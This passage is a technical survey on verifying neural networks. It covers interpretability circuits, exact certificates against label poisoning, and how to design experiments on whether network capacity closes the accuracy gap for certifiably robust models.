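A small circuit shows that a few components are enough for a task on the examples tried when the rest of the model is held at its average values, but in normal use those values vary. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. A proof would have to show that the other 32 can't change the answer on any input. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with ones the model produces on other data.

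Readable circuits are better suited to finding failures. The researchers found that one model trained to close nested lists measures the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and long lists did cause errors, even in dense models of similar ability. An attack can find this kind of counterexample too, but the circuit also explains why the error occurs.

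The circuits can also misrepresent what the model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also tested pruning on a nonsensical task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with more than 95% accuracy. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten components. Pruning can therefore create a behavior that the original model doesn't have.

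Another test used sentences with two names, in which the last word should be "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. Drori set the removed components to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. The results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training.

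A proof would have to bound the difference between the explanation and the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) did this for replacement networks, which reproduce one part of a language model using features that people can label. A verifier proved a limit on how far the replacement's output could be from the original's within a region around the model's internal values on reworded sentences. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the limit grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so the growth wasn't due only to loose bounds.

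Training one replacement network for verifiability lowered the proved limit by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, so the network became both easier to verify and simpler to read. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. Current verifiers can't handle the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer separately from sample sentences. The proofs therefore don't cover every input that the allowed rewordings could produce at a layer.

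### Guarantees against corrupted training labels

An attacker who can change training labels can alter a network without touching its inputs. A guarantee against this attack means that the prediction for a given test image would stay the same if the network were retrained after any r label changes. Testing this directly is infeasible because there are about 100 billion ways to change just two of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, and each would require its own training run.

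Very wide networks avoid this problem because their weights barely change during training. The network then behaves as if its output were a linear function of its weights, and its predictions depend only on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel:

Q(x, x′) = the average, over random initial weights, of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes with each weight. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older method that gives each training example an importance αᵢ between 0 and a chosen limit C. For two classes labeled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

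Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, t).

Changing a label can change all the importances, which is why an earlier exact certificate, LabelCert, could handle only a few hundred training examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, removed this difficulty by making C small. Training maximizes an objective that increases with αᵢ at the rate

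1 − yᵢ Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If C is small enough that C · Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| is at most 1 for every i, this rate is never negative. Every αᵢ therefore rises to C regardless of the labels, and the prediction is the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, t).

The certificate is now easy to compute. Suppose five training examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 9. Changing a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker does best by always changing the label with the largest contribution. The first change lowers the total to 3 and the second to −3, so the prediction withstands exactly one change. A similar calculation gives an exact answer for ten classes, and the method extends to networks trained with a squared-error loss.

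On CIFAR-10, the method certified some test images against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. The best earlier approach splits the data into parts, trains a network on each, and has the networks vote. Each label then affects only one network, but the certificate relies on the assumption that a single changed label can reverse that network's answer. With 1,000 networks, even a unanimous vote can therefore be certified against at most 500 changes. Exact certificates for the individual networks make this assumption unnecessary. With squared-error training, a vote of ten networks was certified against 219 changes on a typical correctly classified image, compared with 173 for 1,000 networks.

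### What infinite width contributes

In these experiments, infinite width makes the trained network predictable but adds little flexibility. The CIFAR-10 network has one hidden layer and no activation functions, so it can compute only linear functions of its inputs. With a small C, it picks the class whose training images have the greatest total similarity to the test image. The inputs are features from SimCLR, a network trained on images without labels, and much of the accuracy probably comes from those features. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only labels.

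A conflict with accuracy remains. A small C protects against false labels by limiting the influence of each training example, but this also restricts what the network can learn from correct labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a small C may not give the best clean accuracy, though they found that accuracy was still competitive.

For a real network, the certificate is only approximate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a result by Gosch and colleagues (2025) that the network's output differs from the support vector machine's by at most order ln w/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. The probability that this bound fails shrinks exponentially with w.

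| Width w | ln w/√w |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 |

The error shrinks slowly as width grows. Increasing the width from 10,000 to a million reduces the error by a factor of less than seven, but makes a matrix connecting two such layers 10,000 times larger. To certify a particular network, the winning class's lead would have to exceed the error even after the label changes. The formula omits a constant factor, so it isn't enough to establish this.

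Sosnin and colleagues published another method in 2025 that does cover networks of ordinary width. It bounds how far label changes could move each weight during training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these bounds become too loose to guarantee anything after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

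## What evidence would confirm or refute the claim about capacity?

The most direct evidence would come from training ordinary and verifiable networks of several sizes on the same data and comparing their accuracy at each size. What the comparison has to show depends on how strong the claim is:

- The weak claim is that extra capacity raises certified accuracy.
- The moderate claim is that extra capacity shrinks the accuracy a verifiable network loses relative to an unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same data.
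- The strong claim is that extra capacity removes that loss.

Existing results support the weak claim for some designs but barely test the other two claims. LipNeXt's certified accuracy rose with size, but the gap between its certified and clean accuracy widened. Hu and colleagues did not train ordinary networks of the same sizes.

### What each claim predicts

Suppose we plot accuracy against the number of parameters. Let S be the ordinary network's clean accuracy at each size, V the verifiable network's clean accuracy, and C the verifiable network's certified accuracy.

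| Claim | Prediction as size grows | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | C rises | C stays flat or falls, even with ample data and settings retuned at each size |
| Moderate | S − V shrinks | S − V stays the same or grows |
| Strong | S − V shrinks to zero | S − V levels off above zero |

The moderate and strong claims need a condition on C, because weakening the certified training can reduce S − V. One solution is to compare networks with the same certified share of correct answers, such as 70%.

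The moderate and strong claims can be hard to tell apart over a limited range of network sizes. If S − V were 16, 12, 10 and 9 points at four sizes, each improvement would be half the previous one, and the loss would level off at 8. If it were 16, 8, 4 and 2, the loss would be approaching zero, but the strong claim would still rest on extrapolation, since the curve could level off beyond the largest network.

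S − V can also shrink just because ordinary networks are close to 100% and have stopped improving, so the task should be hard enough that they still gain from extra size.

A third curve, for networks trained against attacks, would separate the accuracy lost by making networks robust from the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable. More capacity might reduce only one of these losses.

### A hypothetical result

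The numbers in this table are invented. They show how certified accuracy can rise while the cost does not fall.

| Parameters | Ordinary, clean (S) | Attack-trained, clean | Verifiable, clean (V) | Verifiable, certified (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80% | 74% | 62% | 44% |
| 40 million | 84% | 78% | 66% | 47% |
| 160 million | 88% | 82% | 70% | 50% |
| 640 million | 91% | 85% | 73% | 52% |

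Certified accuracy rises by eight points, which confirms the weak claim. But S − V is 18 points at every size, with robustness accounting for 6 and provability for 12, and the difference between ordinary clean accuracy and certified accuracy grows from 36 to 39 points. Capacity helped every kind of network about equally and did not resolve the conflict, though someone who saw only the last two columns might conclude that it was doing so.

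The verifiable networks in the table all certify about 71% of their correct answers. If the comparison instead fixed certified accuracy at 44%, the largest network could give up its extra eight points of certified accuracy to gain clean accuracy, and S − V would probably shrink. Researchers should therefore state in advance which comparison they will use.

Small changes in S − V could be due to variation between training runs. Suppose each accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. A change in S − V between two sizes involves four networks, so its standard deviation would be about one point with a single run of each, or 0.6 with three runs of each.

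### Designing the experiment

An experiment that could distinguish the three claims would go through these steps:

1. Choose one network design and at least five widths, with the largest network having at least 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.
2. At each width, train ordinary, attack-trained and certified networks on the same images, with the same effort spent on tuning.
3. Find a whole Pareto front of certified networks at each width, since a single network could reflect a different balance between the two accuracies.
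4. Run everything twice, once with a fixed training set and once with a training set that grows in proportion to the network.
5. Tune on held-out data, and use the test set only once.
6. Use the same verifier and time limit throughout, and report the share of images left undecided at each width.
7. Repeat at several perturbation radii.
8. Fit a curve to all but the largest width, and publish its prediction before training the largest networks.

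*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a precedent for holding out the largest model size. It trained language-model classifiers of several sizes against attacks and measured the computation needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% while keeping accuracy within two points of its starting value. The computation needed for the largest model fell within the 95% prediction interval of a curve fitted without that model.

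The whole experiment would take a lot of computation. Five widths, two data regimes and three radii give 30 Pareto fronts. At the 300 trials per front that Kaulen and colleagues used, one certified method would need 9,000 training runs. Verifying one SABR front with a limit of 100 seconds per image took them 227 hours, so 30 fronts would take about 6,800 hours, and wider networks would probably take longer. Altstidl and colleagues skipped the size comparison for their ℓ∞ networks because it took too much computation. Starting with Lipschitz networks in the ℓ₂ norm would take less, since certifying an image takes only one run of the network.

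Lipschitz networks can be hard to compare with unconstrained ones because they usually have different layers. Prach and Lampert used one Lipschitz architecture as both the baseline and the certified network, and changed only the training loss. On CIFAR-10, one loss setting gave 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy, and another gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255. Their standard network reached about 94%, so the Lipschitz layers themselves lowered clean accuracy only slightly, and almost all of the drop came from training for large certified margins. Repeating this comparison at several widths would test the moderate claim directly.

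### Why data are the main confounder

A shortage of data can hide the benefit of capacity, because some tasks can't be learned robustly from a small sample by a network of any size. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple task with two classes. The inputs have d features and are scattered around a point θ for one class and −θ for the other. The length of θ is about √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). Up to constant factors, they showed that:

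- one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy;
- about ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, for ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, where ε is at most ¼ and not extremely small;
- with fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples, every learning method has an average robust accuracy close to 50%.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x. With one training example, w·x averages about 10,000 for inputs of the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each feature by ¼ can lower w·x by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. With ten training examples, w contains less noise and the attacker can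 lower w·x by only about 3,800, so the classifier still gets almost every input right.

The lower limit on the number of examples holds because the learner can only estimate θ from the training data. With few examples, the best estimate has entries close to zero, so an attacker can subtract it from the inputs of one class and add it to those of the other. This erases all the information the learner has about the difference between the classes. A larger network can't recover information that isn't in the training data.

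The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 needs only one. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness, even though it lowered the network's capacity. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An experiment on capacity therefore has to keep the design fixed, or researchers could mistake the effect of a better layer for the effect of size.

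Prach and Lampert found that doubling the number of real images in the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. They trained longer on the smaller sets to keep the total computation equal. If each further doubling added as much, raising certified accuracy from 61.7% to 93.2% would take about 80 times as many images, or four million. But when they added generated images without enlarging the network, the gains eventually diminished.

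If an experiment enlarges the network and the dataset together, researchers could mistake gains from data for gains from capacity. An experiment that keeps the dataset small could wrongly refute the weak claim, because Prach and Lampert's networks already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, which left little for more capacity to improve. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

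Certified accuracy on the training images would help distinguish these cases. If it is near 100% while certified accuracy on the test images stays flat, the network is probably short of data. If it is low and doesn't rise with width, extra capacity isn't helping the network fit even the training data verifiably, which is much stronger evidence against the claim.

### Scaling laws as a template

A scaling law is a formula for how a network's loss changes with its size and training data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fits such laws to networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The researchers trained eight networks of one family, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images generated at seven quality settings. The networks almost always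 saw each image only once, so the results reflect the value of new data.

For perfect images, their main formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. For imperfect images, E and B are larger. L is a mixture of the losses with and without attacks.

As N grows with D held constant, the loss in the formula approaches E + B/D^β, not E. A plateau at one dataset size therefore doesn't show that capacity has stopped being useful. To measure E, researchers have to increase both N and D.

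Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula and a simpler law that used only the best result at each level of computation. The three approaches led to similar conclusions. For perfect images, the two formulas gave E values of 0.48 and 0.52, which correspond to about 90% accuracy under attack. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to increase network size and data at about the same rate. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

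They then tested the main formula on two sets of images left out of the fit, and it predicted the results accurately. The formula also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. To check this, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same total computation, and it beat the record holder by about one point. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026) still gave 74% as the record.

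The 90% limit is much less certain than these checks might suggest. The largest training run behind it used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate for human performance extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion. The limit is also not a mathematical one, because the network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images withstood attacks on 99.99% of them at the same radius.

To find out what might cause such a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Using these people's answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the estimates rise to 79.49%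 for the network and 96.46% for people. Three people from one team are a very small sample, but a guarantee at 8/255 may sometimes require a network to keep a label that no longer fits the image, which is a good reason to test the capacity claim at smaller radii too.

These laws describe accuracy under attack, not proofs of robustness. To test the capacity claim, researchers could fit the same kind of formula to the error rates of ordinary, attack-trained and certified networks. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so the certified networks' E minus the ordinary networks' E is the clean accuracy that certification would still lose. If the strong claim is true, this difference is zero.

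The attack-trained results also show why the baseline has to match the certified network in size, design and data. At 8/255, SortNet's best certified accuracy with generated images is 41.8%, about 32 points below the accuracy under attack of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. But it is less than a point below that of an attack-trained CNN7, which reached 42.48%. Most of the 32-point gap could therefore come from differences in size, design and data rather than from the requirement that robustness be provable.

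### Other ways to get a misleading result

Comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the vision models it compared also differed in design and training. The attacks included random changes and geometric masks, so the trend may not hold for worst-case changes, let alone for proofs of robustness.

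Each width also needs its own search for good settings, as the experiments by Wu, Chen and colleagues showed. With equal computation, a larger network trains on fewer images than a smaller one, so it can perform worse even if it would perform better with equal data.

A verifier's time limit can favor small networks, because large ones usually take longer to verify. Suppose a verifier certifies 50% of images for a small network and leaves 2% undecided, but certifies 48% for a large one and leaves 10% undecided. The large network could be robust on up to 58% of images, so its lower score might be due only to the time limit.

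Certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the original program for certifying GloRo networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius where attacks could still find counterexamples. A common cause of such errors is estimating Lipschitz constants with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the constant is too small and the certified radius is too large. Low-precision arithmetic, which makes very large networks practical, can also affect whether their certificates are valid. Researchers should therefore attack certified images within the certified radius at every network size, since a single successful attack would expose an error.

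### Theorems that would decide the matter

A theorem could confirm the claim by giving a practical network size at which a known training method, with a realistic number of examples, finds a network that is accurate on new data and that a fast verifier can certify. Existing theorems cover parts of this. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and shortcut connections can approximate any single-output function with that constant. The proof doesn't show that training finds such networks. The 2022 convergence theorem of Wang, Shi and colleagues covers IBP training, but only its results on the training data.

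The law of robustness and its extension by von Berg and colleagues give only a minimum network size, which may not be sufficient. For CIFAR-10's original training images, that minimum is about 154 million parameters if we ignore unknown constants. A LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters exceeds it, but when trained without generated images, the network certified only 43.3% of test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 108/255.

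A theorem could refute the claim by proving that, for data like real images, every accurate network that a fast verifier can certify must be impractically large. To show that certification is the reason for the size, it would also have to prove that a much smaller network could be accurate and robust if it didn't have to be certifiable. The exponential lower bound of Li, Jin and colleagues doesn't do this, because it applies to all robust networks and so concerns the size that robustness requires. The limit that Mirman and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer comes closer, because it concerns IBP proofs and not robustness itself. But deeper networks can escape that limit, and a verifier that splits neurons might too, so a decisive theorem would have to cover both.
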